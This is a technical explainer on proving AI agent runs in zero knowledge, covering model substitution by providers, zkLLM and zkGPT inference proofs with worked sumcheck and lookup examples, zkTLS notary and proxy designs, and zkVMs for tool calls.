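# Zero-knowledge proofs of whole agent transcripts: model inference and tool calls in one proof

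## Agent transcripts and what a proof can say about them

An AI agent is a program that alternates between running a language model and calling tools, such as a web search, a database query or a code interpreter, until it has finished a task. Usually a company runs these steps on its own servers and returns only the outcome, so the user cannot tell whether the advertised model produced the answer or whether the tool results behind it are real. To address this, the company can return the answer with a zero-knowledge proof of the run, a short piece of cryptographic data that anyone can check in far less time than the run took. A successful check shows that the run followed stated rules but doesn't reveal the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) or other private data. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced zero-knowledge proofs in 1985, and researchers have been applying them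 to whole agent runs since late 2025.

### The agent loop

In *VET Your Agent*, Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) define an agent in terms of a model and its tools. A tool is a function that takes text and returns text. The model takes the whole transcript so far and returns text and a set of tool calls, each with a tool's name and an input. Ordinary software around the model carries out the calls, appends the results to the transcript and runs the model again. The text that a tool returns is called an observation, and the agent transcript is the ordered record of instructions, model output, tool calls and observations.

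Suppose a user asks an assistant for the price of a share. At first, the transcript contains the provider's instructions and the user's question. The model runs on this text and outputs a call to a price-lookup tool, with the share's ticker symbol as the argument. The tool returns "57", which the software appends to the transcript. The model then runs on the longer transcript and writes that the share costs 57 dollars. The run ends because this output contains no further tool call.

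Even this short transcript contains text from several sources. The language model generated the call and the final answer token by token, a token being a word or a piece of one. The "57" in the observation came from the tool, although it sits in the same transcript and the model takes it as input like any other text. A proof about the transcript therefore has to track the source of each token and show that the model-written tokens follow from the model's computation and the observation tokens from the tool.

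### What a provider could change

Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) present *zkAgent* as the first system to prove an agent's execution, and they assume that the provider is malicious. The provider runs the model and the hosted tools, so it could substitute another model for the advertised one or fabricate an observation to steer what the agent does next. Running the agent loop on the user's own machine helps little, because the model and the hosted tools still run behind the provider's API. In the price example, a cheaper model might garble the number. The provider might also give the genuine model a fabricated observation of "75", and the model, working as advertised, would report that the share costs 75.

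The obvious motive for swapping the model is money. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives the example of a provider that bills for Llama-3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, but serves the 70-billion-parameter version or a quantized copy, which stores the weights at lower numerical precision. Song (2026) lists subtler ways to save money in *FlashProve-Next*, a design for proving individual API responses. The provider can skip some of the model's layers, truncate the context, lower the reasoning budget, use a cheaper set of hidden instructions, or return a cached answer to a similar earlier request.

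*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined "shadow" APIs, which resell access to well-known models. It found one that charged the official rate for GPT-5 while its responses carried the statistical fingerprint of GLM-4-9B, a low-cost open model. This suggests that the reseller substituted one model for the other, but a fingerprint is indirect evidence. A finding about resellers also gives little basis for estimating how often large developers substitute models, if they do so at all.

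Auditors can look for model substitution using only the returned text. Substitution is hard to detect when a provider swaps the model on only a small share of requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), which presents a method for such audits, also describes this as the economically relevant case, because the provider saves money while most responses remain genuine. The method requires a copy of the advertised model's weights, so it doesn't help with a closed model. It also tests an endpoint over many requests, whereas the user who asked for a price wants to know about one answer.

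Grigor and colleagues instead trust the companies behind the model and tool APIs and suspect the host, the party that runs the loop between them. They cite developers who impersonated their own agents for financial gain and others who allegedly manipulated outputs to advertise crypto tokens. Evidence that a reply came from the model company's server is enough if the host is the suspect, but not if the model company is, because it does not show what ran on that server.

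### The vocabulary of proofs

A proof system starts from a relation, a rule that determines which combinations of public and private inputs are valid. The public inputs are called the statement, and the private inputs are called the witness. Zcash's *Proof systems*, a reference text from the cryptocurrency project, defines the witness to include the intermediate values of the computation as well. The prover makes the proof and the verifier checks it. For the price question, the prover is the provider, and the verifier is the user or anyone the user forwards the proof to. The statement contains the question, the answer and an identifier for the model. The witness contains the weights, any hidden instructions and all the model's intermediate values.

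The identifier has to be a commitment, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them. The provider commits first, and every later proof refers to the committed weights. Otherwise the provider could choose weights after the fact, and the proof would establish almost nothing, because for almost any answer there are some weights that produce it. The commitment doesn't show that the weights belong to the advertised model. Evidence for that has to come from outside the proof, for instance from an evaluator who tested the committed model.

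Completeness means that an honest prover can always produce a proof that the verifier accepts. For example, if the lookup returned 57 and the committed model reported it, the provider can prove this. Soundness is the guarantee against cheating. Grigor and colleagues define it for agents using the set of authentic messages, those that occur in some valid execution trace as the model's text or as the input to a tool. A scheme is sound if no efficient adversary can produce a message outside this set together with an accepted proof, except with negligible probability. A probability is negligible if, as the security parameter grows (roughly, the length of the keys and hashes), it eventually falls below one divided by any given polynomial in that parameter.

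That definition requires only that a valid trace exist. This is weaker than it looks, because language models usually pick their tokens at random from a computed distribution, so a great many answers occur in some valid trace. Grigor and colleagues add in a footnote that an actual run must have generated the message. The standard tool for this is knowledge soundness, which requires the prover to have known a witness. Formally, an algorithm that observes how the prover generates the proof must be able to compute the witness from what it observes. Song adopts this notion, so the guarantee is that the provider holds a trace that complies with the rules. The proof does not establish on which machine the provider computed the trace, or whether it did so after sending the answer. Song argues that this is harmless, because recomputing a compliant trace takes at least as much computation as honest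 inference (running the model in the ordinary way).

Zero knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing from the proof except that the statement is true. Formally, there must be a simulator, an algorithm that sees only the public statement but produces proofs that no efficient observer can tell from real ones. If one exists, real proofs cannot leak the witness, which is the prover's secret input. How much a proof hides depends on what its designers put into the public statement. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026), which proves a model's computation in pieces, keeps the weights secret but treats the architecture as public. Song also wants to hide the model's width and number of layers.

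A SNARK is a short proof that requires no back-and-forth between the two parties, so the provider can attach it to the answer and third parties can check it later. Zcash's definition requires only that the proof be short relative to the computation. Systems for agents also need checking to take little computation, since a user who had to do as much work as the provider would gain nothing over rerunning the model.

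### From separate claims to one run

With these terms it is possible to spell out what a verifier of the price answer would want to establish:

1. The committed model wrote these tokens, both the lookup call and the final answer, given the text before them.
2. The lookup that took place had the arguments that the model wrote.
3. The named source returned this result to that lookup. For a web server the evidence can come from zkTLS, a family of methods for proving that data arrived from a given server over an encrypted connection. For a program it can come from a zkVM, a virtual machine that outputs a proof of what the program computed.
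4. The model then read that same result before it answered.

The four claims don't cover whether the result is true. If the source has the price wrong, all four can hold and the answer will still be wrong. Song explicitly excludes the truth of external tool outputs from the guarantee.

The claim about the model's writing and the claim about the source each concern a single computation, so a proof of that computation is enough. The other two claims assert that a value in one computation equals a value in another, and separate proofs fail to show this. Suppose the provider holds a valid proof that the source returned "57". It then runs the committed model on a transcript in which the observation reads "75", and obtains a valid proof that the model wrote "The share costs 75 dollars". If the observation is part of the witness in both proofs, the verifier accepts both and believes the wrong price.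 The proofs show that the source returned some result and that the model received some result, but not that the two results were the same. The provider can also cheat on the arguments by looking up a different share from the one the model requested and returning its genuine price.

When nothing is secret, the verifier can simply read both statements and compare them. Grigor and colleagues build their scheme on this idea. Their verifier checks that every component proof is valid and that the transcript reconstructed from them is consistent. They prove that the combined proof is sound if the component proofs are. If the verifier accepts a false output with a consistent transcript, at least one component proof must be forged. The probability of that is at most the sum of the forgery probabilities for the individual proofs, which stays negligible for a transcript of bounded length. The theorem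 covers only adversaries that every component proof resists, so if the tool proof depends on an honest third party, the proof of the whole run does too, however strong the model proof is.

The verifier cannot compare values by eye when the observation or the hidden instructions must stay private. There are two ways to enforce equality between private values.

One is to check a proof inside another proof. Checking is itself a computation, so a prover can prove that it ran the check and that the check succeeded. *Zecale* (2020), a design for aggregating proofs on the Ethereum blockchain, traces the idea to work by Valiant in 2008 and credits Ben-Sasson and colleagues with the first practical version for SNARKs based on elliptic curves. The difficulty was that proofs on an elliptic curve concern computations in one number system, but checking them requires arithmetic in another, and translating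 between the two takes a lot of computation. The solution was to use a pair of curves, each suited to checking proofs made on the other. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) describes such a pair in Pickles, the proof system of the Mina blockchain, where the time to check the outermost proof stays constant however many proofs are inside it.

For the price question, the outer computation would hold the result "57" as a private value, run the checker for the tool proof on it, and place the same value in the model's input. Because both steps use the same value, the provider could not give the model "75" instead. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the technique along a conversation, so that the proof for each turn takes in a hash of the previous state and a recursive proof. The user ends up with a single object to check. The prover has more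 work to do, because it must express the entire checking procedure as part of the computation to be proved.

The other way leaves the proofs separate and puts a hash of the shared value into both statements. The provider picks a random string, hashes it together with "57", and publishes the hash. The tool proof shows that the source's result, combined with that string, produces the published hash, and the model proof shows the same for the observation the model read. The verifier checks that both statements contain the same hash. Since nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash, a match means the model read the result the source returned. The random string is needed because prices are easy to guess. Without it, a verifier could find the price by hashing every plausible number until one matched.

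Sanjaya and colleagues use a commitment in this role inside a single model. They split the computation into partitions, commit once to the values that pass from one partition to the next, and use that commitment in the proofs on both sides of the cut, with fresh random masks to keep the values hidden. Once the commitments are made, the proofs don't depend on one another, so the prover can generate them in parallel. Song links the turns of a conversation similarly. The public record of each turn is a hash of the previous record, digests of the request and response, the hidden history and a random value. The proof for the next turn opens this record and shows that the model received the same history. A verifier checks the whole conversation by following the chain and checking each turn's proof, so the work grows with the number of turns.

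Links of either kind connect the parts of a run but don't show that the run is new. According to Zcash's text, someone can present an old valid proof again, and a provider could do so with yesterday's answer of 57. To prevent this, Song has the client choose a fresh random number of at least 128 bits, called a nonce, for each request and makes it part of the statement, so yesterday's proof fails against today's request. The nonce alone doesn't show when the lookup happened, because a provider could still insert yesterday's genuine tool proof into a new run unless that proof also includes the nonce or a time the verifier can check.

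## Proving a single model inference, 2024 to 2025

The language model accounts for most of the computation in an agent run, so researchers first had to find a way to prove a single forward pass. In a forward pass, a transformer (the usual architecture for language models) reads a sequence of tokens and computes a list of numbers for each position. The numbers at the last position determine the probabilities for the next token. Earlier provers were mostly built for image classifiers. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) calls zkLLM, published in 2024, a milestone because it extended such proofs to language models with up to 13 billion parameters.

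### Turning the model into integers

Proof systems calculate with whole numbers modulo a large prime p, so sums and products wrap around when they reach p. Language models normally run on floating-point numbers, so the provider must first build an integer model by multiplying every weight and activation (an intermediate value of the computation) by a scaling factor and rounding. With a factor of 16, the weight 0.7 becomes 11 and the activation 1.3 becomes 21. Their product, 231, includes the factor twice, so the provider divides by 16 and rounds again to get 14. This represents 14/16 = 0.875, while the exact product is 0.91. Larger factors give smaller errors. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) used a factor of 65,536.

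Converting a model to integers reduces its quality only slightly. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. Sun and colleagues found that the perplexity of the open model Llama-2-7B on a standard web corpus rose from 7.036 to 7.049 after conversion. *zkGPT* (Qu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a rise from 29.3 to 29.5 for the much smaller GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. However, the proof covers only the integer model, which may choose a different token from the floating-point original when two candidates are almost equally likely. A provider who wants to prove every answer would have to serve the integer model to its users.

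### Checking a matrix product at a random point

Matrix multiplication makes up most of the arithmetic in a forward pass. The verifier can check each multiplication by compressing the matrices with random numbers and comparing the results. This takes much less work than repeating the multiplication, which would also require the secret weights.

Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The prover claims that the product C = AB has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). After the prover commits to C, the verifier draws two random numbers, say u = 2 and v = 3. The weights 1−u = −1 and u = 2 combine the two rows of a matrix into one, and the weights 1−v = −2 and v = 3 combine two columns into one.

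- Combining the rows of A gives −1·(1, 2) + 2·(3, 4) = (5, 6).
- Combining the columns of B gives −2·(5, 7) + 3·(6, 8) = (8, 10).
- Multiplying these two vectors gives 5·8 + 6·10 = 100.
- Combining the rows of C gives (67, 78), and combining those two numbers gives −2·67 + 3·78 = 100.

The two results agree. If the prover had claimed 51 instead of 50 in the bottom right corner, the rows of C would combine to (67, 80) and the final value would be 106, so the verifier would reject. An error of 1 in that corner changes the result by u·v, which is zero only if the verifier draws u = 0 or v = 0. For any set of wrong entries in a 2×2 product, the chance that the results still match is at most 2/p, which is negligible in zkLLM, where p is about 2^254. The prover must fix C before the verifier draws u and v, because a prover who knew them in advance could choose errors that cancel.

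For larger matrices, the compressed values follow the same identity, C̃(u, v) = Σ Ã(u, i)·B̃(i, v), where the sum runs over the columns of A, and u and v become lists of random numbers. The tilde marks a matrix's multilinear extension, a polynomial that returns the matrix's entries when its inputs are all zeros and ones, and a mixture of entries for other inputs.

The verifier still lacks the vectors (5, 6) and (8, 10), since calculating them requires all of A and B. The sumcheck protocol, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan published in 1992, lets the prover do this calculation too.

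1. The prover takes the line through 5 and 6, which is 5 + X, and the line through 8 and 10, which is 8 + 2X. At X = 0 and X = 1 these lines return the entries of the two vectors.
2. The prover sends the product of the lines, g(X) = 40 + 18X + 2X².
3. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100.
4. The verifier draws a random value for X, say 4, and calculates g(4) = 144. It then needs only one value from each line, 9 and 16, to confirm that 9·16 = 144.

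A prover who claimed the wrong total of 106 would need a different polynomial, such as 43 + 18X + 2X², which passes the third step because 43 + 63 = 106. At X = 4 it gives 147, and the verifier rejects it. Two different quadratic polynomials agree at no more than two points, so a random draw has almost no chance of hiding the change.

For vectors with 4,096 entries, the protocol takes 12 rounds, each halving the number of terms. At the end, the verifier needs one value of the weight matrix's extension and one of the activation matrix's. The prover shows that the weight value agrees with the committed weights. The activation value becomes a claim about the previous layer, which the next sumcheck tests. Sun and colleagues repeat this process from the output back to the input.

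The check also takes the prover relatively few operations. Multiplying an m×n matrix by an n×k matrix takes about mnk multiplications, while a specialized sumcheck takes the prover time proportional to mn + nk. Other random-evaluation checks offer a similar saving. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* compresses the matrices using powers of a single random number z. For the example above, with z = 2, both sides of its identity equal 635. The paper also uses the same compressed value to show that a layer's input equals the previous layer's output.

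In the protocol described so far, the verifier has to be online to send its random draws. The Fiat–Shamir transformation removes this requirement by deriving each draw from a hash of the prover's earlier messages, so that the prover cannot choose it freely. Zero knowledge requires a further change, because values such as 9 and 16 reveal something about the matrices. Sun and colleagues use versions of sumcheck that hide these values. Qu and colleagues write that masking polynomials can make their protocol zero-knowledge, but they do not report the overhead separately.

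### Checking the other operations against tables

Softmax, normalization and activation functions involve exponentials, square roots and comparisons, which are awkward to express with only additions and multiplications. In a lookup argument, the prover and verifier agree on a table of permitted values, and the prover shows that every value in a secret list is in the table. For example, to prove that 231/16 rounds to 14, the prover shows that the remainder, 231 − 16·14 = 7, is in a table of the integers from −8 to 7. Answers of 15 and 13 would leave remainders of −9 and 23, which are not in the table.

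Sun and colleagues' lookup argument, tlookup, checks that every entry in a secret list appears in a table by comparing two sums of fractions. Suppose the table is (0, 1, 2, 3) and the list is (1, 3, 3). The prover counts how often each table entry occurs in the list, here (0, 1, 0, 2), and commits to the list and the counts. The list gives the sum 1/(X+1) + 1/(X+3) + 1/(X+3), and the table and counts give 1/(X+1) + 2/(X+3). These are the same function of X, so they agree at whatever point the verifier draws. If the list contained a 4, its sum would include 1/(X+4), which the table could not produce with any choice of counts. Sumcheck then confirms the totals. The prover can calculate the fractions independently, which suits a graphics processor (GPU).

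To check a function such as an activation, the prover and verifier use a table of its inputs and outputs. They combine each pair (x, y) into the single number x + αy, where α is random, and run the same test. Except with negligible probability, the prover passes only if every pair in its list is in the table.

The difficulty is table size. A table covering every 16-bit input has 65,536 entries, while one covering every 32-bit input has about 4.3 billion. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* describes a method that splits long inputs into pieces of 5 to 12 bits, each with its own small table.

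Splitting alone is not enough for softmax, which attention uses to set how much each position draws on the others. Softmax takes the exponential of each score in a row and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, which gives positive weights that sum to 1. Each weight therefore depends on the whole row, and even a row of 32 scores with 16 bits each has 2^512 possible values, too many to list in a table.

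Sun and colleagues avoid the division in zkAttn, a part of zkLLM. The prover subtracts a constant from every score in the row, chosen so that the exponentials sum to 1. It then breaks each shifted score into digits. Since e^(−2.3) = e^(−2)·e^(−0.3), it can look up the exponential for each digit in a small table and multiply the results. Their experiments used five tables of 65,536 entries each. The proof checks the constant only indirectly, by checking that the finished row sums to 1 within a set tolerance. A slightly wrong constant can pass this test, so the proof guarantees the softmax only up to an error bound. Sun and colleagues put the total error at about 0.01, comparable to the rounding error of the 16-bit floating-point numbers that language models commonly use.

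Qu and colleagues have the prover supply the result of a division or square root and then check it with inequalities. For example, to prove that the square root of 27 rounds to 5, the prover shows that 4·27 = 108 lies between (2·5 − 1)² = 81 and (2·5 + 1)² − 1 = 120. A result of 6 would fail because its lower limit is 121. They use a table for exponentials. They replace GELU, GPT-2's activation function, with a simpler approximation whose average error is about 0.005, so the proved model also differs from the original in this respect.

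Checks of this kind can take up most of the proving time, so Qu and colleagues merge adjacent rounding steps. Normalization requires a mean, a variance and a square root, and calculating them one after another means rounding three times. Combining the formulas means rounding only once. They also rearrange the circuit, the network of additions and multiplications to be proved, so that many processor threads can work on it at once. With both changes, the proof for GPT-2 took 21.8 seconds, of which lookups still took 12.1. It took 33.2 seconds without merged rounding and 36.5 seconds without the rearranged circuit.

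### Measured costs of zkLLM and zkGPT

Sun and colleagues ran zkLLM on one Nvidia A100 GPU with 40 GB of memory, using inputs of 2,048 tokens. Qu and colleagues ran zkGPT on a server with a 16-core Intel Xeon processor and no GPU.

| System | Model | Tokens in the input | Time to prove | Proof size | Time to verify |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 2,048 | 620 s | 183 kB | 2.36 s |
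| zkLLM | Llama-2-13B | 2,048 | 803 s | 188 kB | 3.95 s |
| zkGPT | GPT-2 | not stated with the result | 21.8 s | 101 kB | 0.35 s |

With zkLLM the provider also has to commit to the weights once for each model, which took 531 seconds for Llama-2-7B.

In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) estimate that the overhead of generating a SNARK is typically 1,000 times the original computation or more. They consider it unacceptable to wait around 15 minutes for a proof, as with the largest models in zkLLM, because ordinary inference is very fast and providers run it many times.

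Anchuri and colleagues propose checking only a few randomly chosen paths through the network instead. This reduces proving time from minutes to milliseconds. But the guarantee is weaker, meant to detect whether a substantially different model was run, and the check reveals some of the model's internal values.

Qu and colleagues report that zkGPT proves GPT-2 inference in under 25 seconds, 279 times faster than a system by Hao and colleagues and 185 times faster than ZKML, both from 2024. The comparison with ZKML is more reliable, because the 4,026 seconds they report for it was with 32 processor threads, the same number they used for zkGPT. Hao and colleagues had not released their code, so the 6,096 seconds behind the 279-fold speedup is a sum of figures from their paper. In the same comparison, zkLLM took 15.8 seconds on an A100 GPU, less than zkGPT. Qu and colleagues argue that zkGPT uses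 its hardware more efficiently, since the A100 has about 30 times the computing power of their processor. But that ratio is for floating-point arithmetic, and provers mostly do integer arithmetic, so it is only a rough guide.

Later work pointed out that the zkGPT result does not state the number of tokens, and the time means little without it. The number can be inferred from other parts of the paper. After merging, the activation function in one block of GPT-2 requires 98,304 rounding steps, one for each of 3,072 internal values per token, which gives 32 tokens. The matrix sizes in the benchmarks also suggest 32, about the length of a long sentence. Sun and colleagues needed 73.9 seconds on 2,048 tokens for OPT-125M, a model about the same size as the GPT-2 version tested with zkGPT. The zkGPT and zkLLM times in the table come from different models, hardware and input lengths, so they do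 not show which prover is faster.

### What the proofs left out

Neither system proves the whole path from a user's text to the model's reply. Before the forward pass, software splits the text into tokens and replaces each token with a list of numbers from the model's embedding table. In zkGPT, the resulting matrix is the public input, and the proof starts there. The operations listed in the zkLLM paper don't include the embedding lookup either. The verifier can redo these steps if the embedding table is public, but if the table is secret, the verifier cannot tell whether the matrix represents the right text. In the share-price example, the provider could then submit the embeddings of a transcript that reads "75" where the tool returned "57".

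A public input also weakens privacy. Anyone with the embedding table can use the embeddings to recover the text, including any hidden instructions at the start of the transcript.

At the output end, zkGPT proves the computation only up to the model's output embedding. To get a token from it, the provider must still score every token in the vocabulary and choose one. If the provider takes the highest-scoring token, a complete proof must show that none of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary scored higher than the chosen one. If the provider samples at random, the proof must also fix the source of randomness so that the provider can't repeat the draw until it gets a token it likes.

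These statements don't cover tool calls, so a proof of the forward pass can be valid even if a tool result in the model's input was invented.

### Repeating the proof for every token

Each forward pass produces one new token, so an answer takes many passes. Software appends each token to the transcript and runs the model again. The direct way to prove a full answer is to prove every pass.

For an answer of 500 tokens, the provider would need 500 proofs. At the proving time Sun and colleagues measured for Llama-2-7B at 2,048 tokens, they would take about 86 hours. The user would receive about 92 MB of proofs and spend almost 20 minutes checking them. Proving a GPT-2 answer of the same length with zkGPT would take about 3 hours, even if every proof took no longer than the one for 32 tokens.

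Most of this work is repetition. With a 1,000-token prompt, the first proof covers 1,000 positions, the next 1,001, and so on up to 1,499, for a total of 624,750. The model reads only 1,499 distinct positions, and the last pass covers all of them.

In ordinary use, providers avoid the repetition by storing intermediate values from earlier positions and calculating only those for the new position. A prover could similarly commit to the stored values and link each proof to the one before. This would save less than it does in ordinary inference, because the sumcheck for a matrix product takes time proportional to mn + nk, and nk, the number of weights in the matrix, stays the same however few tokens the proof covers. For a 4,096×4,096 weight matrix, the formula gives about 16.8 million steps for one token and 25.2 million for 2,048 tokens. Lookups grow with the number of tokens, but proving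 the matrix products for many positions together takes far less work than proving them one position at a time. The zkAgent system of February 2026 does this for an entire transcript, with one forward pass over the finished text.

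## Authenticating tool calls and chaining turns, up to December 2025

Tool results need their own evidence. Many tools are web services, which agents reach over TLS, the protocol that encrypts and authenticates traffic on HTTPS sites. TLS lets the provider verify that a price came from the right server, but it doesn't give the provider a way to prove this to the user.

### Why a recorded web session convinces nobody

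A TLS session begins with a handshake, in which the server presents a certificate and signs its part of a key exchange. The client and the server then calculate the same secret session keys, which they use to encrypt each message and attach a tag, a short value that only a holder of the keys can produce. If the provider receives "57" with a valid tag and did not write the message itself, the server must have written it.

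The user cannot reason this way, because the provider might have written the message. After a genuine handshake, the provider can encrypt "75" with the session keys, calculate a valid tag, and replace the server's reply in its record with the result. The server's signature doesn't expose the change, because it covers only the key exchange, not the messages that follow.

A zero-knowledge proof about the record does not show that the record is genuine. In *DECO*, a design for proving where web data came from, Zhang, Maram and colleagues (2019) consider a client that records its encrypted session and proves that every message decrypts properly and carries a valid tag. They conclude that this fails because the client has the keys, so it can put any message into the record and still satisfy the proof. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026), from an open-source project that builds zkTLS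 software, adds that no later cryptography can make the record trustworthy if the client ran the session alone. A second party has to take part during the session.

### Splitting the session keys

In MPC-TLS, the client and a second party, the notary, jointly carry out the client's side of the handshake, so neither holds the complete session keys. They use multi-party computation (MPC), which lets several parties compute a function of their secret inputs without revealing them to one another. The web server still runs ordinary TLS.

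Small numbers show how Zhang and colleagues' key exchange works. All calculations here are modulo 23.

1. The server picks the secret 6 and sends 5⁶ = 8.
2. The notary picks the secret 3 and sends 5³ = 10 to the client.
3. The client picks the secret 4, calculates 5⁴ = 4, and sends the server the product 4·10 = 17.
4. The server calculates 17⁶ = 12, which is the secret behind the session keys.
5. The client calculates 8⁴ = 2 and the notary calculates 8³ = 6. Since 2·6 = 12, they hold the server's secret between them, but neither knows it.

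Real sessions use points on an elliptic curve and much larger secrets, so that nobody can work back from the 8 to the 6. The client and the notary then use two-party computation to derive the session keys from their two parts. Zhang and colleagues wrote this calculation as a circuit with 779,213 AND gates. They explain the rest of the session for a type of encryption that uses one key to encrypt and another for tags. The client receives the encryption key but only a share of the tag key.

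1. The client encrypts its request, calculates the tag jointly with the notary, and sends both to the server.
2. The server returns the encrypted price with a tag.
3. The client sends the encrypted reply to the notary and can no longer change it.
4. The notary releases its share of the tag key, and the client checks the server's tag.

To substitute "75", the client would have to produce a valid tag before the last step, without the full tag key. The notary never receives the encryption key, so it doesn't learn the price. If the type of encryption uses a single key for both encrypting and creating tags, the parties must share that key and encrypt jointly, which takes more computation.

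The client can now reveal the whole reply or prove something about part of it. It can also prove that the request followed an agreed template. Zhang and colleagues describe a template for requesting a named share's price on a given date, with a secret access key filled in. Proving that the request matches this template prevents the provider from looking up a different share and keeps the access key hidden.

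Revealing only part of a reply also allows another kind of fraud. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a bank customer sends customer service a message containing a false balance, views the message on the bank's website, and reveals only the false balance. That fragment did come from the bank's server, but it isn't the customer's balance. A provider could do the same with any service that repeats the client's text in its reply. To prevent this, the provider must also prove where the fragment appears in the reply's structure, for instance that it is the value of the price field.

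Zhang and colleagues tested their protocol over a wide-area network and measured 2.85 seconds for the handshake, 2.52 seconds for the joint work on the request, and 3 to 13 seconds for the proofs in their applications. In *Lightweight Authentication of Web Data via Garble-Then-Prove*, Xie, Yang and colleagues attribute much of the overhead to DECO's general-purpose protection against cheating during the two-party computation. They use a lighter joint computation followed by a zero-knowledge proof. In *Deploying TLS Oracles Using Interactive ZK*, Xie (2025) reports that this method is up to ten times faster than other MPC-TLS systems, though the benchmark comes from his own company, Primus Labs, which offers such tools.

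### Trust in the notary

A user who acts as the notary needs to trust only the web server, but must be online for every tool call. The result also convinces no one else, because the user and the provider could have made up the session together. According to TLSNotary, every current zkTLS protocol has this limit.

To produce evidence that others can check, the provider needs an independent notary, which takes part in the session and signs a commitment to what the client and server exchanged. *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol* (2024) explains that the notary can sign without seeing the plaintext, and that the client can remove sensitive parts before sharing the signed data. Anyone can check the signature later. However, a notary that colludes with the provider can sign for a session that never took place, and checking the signature will not detect this.

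The user can reduce this risk by requiring signatures from several independent notaries. In MPC-TLS each notary needs a separate session, so this method works best for data that stays the same between requests. It works less well for language models, because a model that picks its tokens at random may give a different reply in each session. Splitting one notary's role among several parties would avoid this problem. Grigor and colleagues list this as one way to set up a notary, but TLSNotary wrote in June 2026 that it was not yet practical.

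### Recording the encrypted traffic at a proxy

Proxy-TLS does without the joint handshake. The client runs an ordinary TLS session and holds all the keys, but its traffic passes through the notary, which forwards and records the encrypted messages. The client can still encrypt a false "75", but the notary has already recorded what arrived from the server. TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) describes how the client then proves, in zero knowledge, what the recorded messages contain:

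1. The client proves that it derived the session keys correctly from a secret that only the two ends of the handshake know.
2. It proves that these keys decrypt the messages that closed the handshake, and that those messages contain the values the secret should give.
3. The notary and the client check the tags on the server's replies under the same keys.

The proof of the keys is important because recording a message encrypted with AES-GCM, a widely used method, doesn't always determine its content unless something else determines the key. In *Proxying Is Enough*, Luo, Jia and colleagues (2025) define a property called context unforgeability, which roughly means that nobody can find a second key that also opens a given encrypted message. They show that AES-GCM lacks this property and that ChaCha20-Poly1305, another common method, has it. They also find that some TLS-based protocols are unsafe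 with a bare proxy for this kind of reason, and that safety depends on variable padding in the messages.

Proxy-TLS requires an honest notary and a secure network path between the notary and the server. If the provider can redirect traffic on that path, for example by tampering with internet routing, it can let the genuine handshake through and then insert its own encrypted "75". MPC-TLS prevents this because the provider lacks the full keys during the session.

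The proxy is much faster than MPC-TLS. TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) tested both with a 1 KB request and a 2 KB reply on simulated connections. MPC-TLS took 14.5 seconds on home cable, 10.4 on mobile 5G and 3.6 on fiber, while the proxy took 1.6, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. Before an MPC-TLS session begins, the client must also upload about 30 MB of material for the joint computation, which takes about 52 seconds on a 5-megabit connection.

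Longer replies add little time if the client reveals them in full. In another test on cable, TLSNotary (2026) found that the proxy took about 1.6 seconds for fully revealed replies of any size from 1 KB to 51 KB. When part of the reply was hidden, the time rose from 1.66 to 4.56 seconds over the same range. Tool results are often public, so an agent can usually reveal them. For larger hidden content, Xie reports just under two minutes for a 200 KB image from ChatGPT.

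At the time of the tests, PSE, the group behind TLSNotary, listed support for TLS 1.3, the newest version of the protocol, as paused. It planned a production release for the second half of 2026.

### Replacing the notary with trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The hardware can sign a statement identifying the program running there. In a TEE proxy, a program running in the TEE connects to the web server, reads the reply, and signs it. The user then trusts the chip manufacturer and the program instead of a notary's operator.

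| Method | Who holds the session keys | What the user trusts besides the web server | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC-TLS | Client and notary, in shares | The notary does not collude with the provider | 3.6–14.5 s per request (TLSNotary) |
| Proxy-TLS | Client | As for MPC-TLS, and nobody redirects traffic between notary and server | 1.0–1.6 s per request (TLSNotary) |
| TEE proxy | Program in the TEE | The chip, its manufacturer and the program | Up to 18% added to a model API call (Grigor and colleagues) |

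The TEE proxy adds so little overhead because it needs no zero-knowledge proof. But it handles passwords, hidden instructions and replies in plaintext, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from TEEs. Grigor and colleagues consider trusting a notary a strictly weaker assumption than trusting a TEE. This is true for privacy, because a dishonest MPC-TLS notary still cannot read the data. It is less clear for integrity, because the user trusts an organization instead of a chip. Xie recommends running the notary inside a TEE. Someone who broke into that TEE could forge signatures but still could not read the plaintext.

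### Tools that are programs

zkTLS is useful only when someone other than the provider controls the web server. For a calculator or code interpreter on the provider's own machines, the provider could make its server return any result and obtain a genuine web proof for it. It can instead prove the tool's computation in a zkVM.

Lin and colleagues define a zkVM proof as showing that P(x_pub, x_prv) = y and that the program P matches a published commitment, where x_pub and x_prv are the public and private inputs and y is the output. If the provider changes the program, the program's commitment changes, and if the provider changes a public input or the output, the proof no longer fits the statement.

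Suppose a tool calculates the value of a shareholding. The zkVM translates the program into simple processor instructions, such as loading the price (57), loading the number of shares (12), multiplying them, and outputting 684. It records the processor's state, meaning the contents of its registers and memory, after every instruction. The proof shows that the first state contains the inputs, that each later state results from applying the next instruction to the previous state, and that the last state contains the output. For a code interpreter, the committed program is the interpreter and the model's code is an input, so one commitment covers every call.

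The tool has to be deterministic, so that the same inputs always give the same output. A program that reads a clock, a random number or a web page is not deterministic unless those values are also treated as inputs. The proof then holds for whatever values the provider supplied. If the price should come from an exchange, the zkVM proof has to be combined with zkTLS evidence that the 57 came from that exchange.

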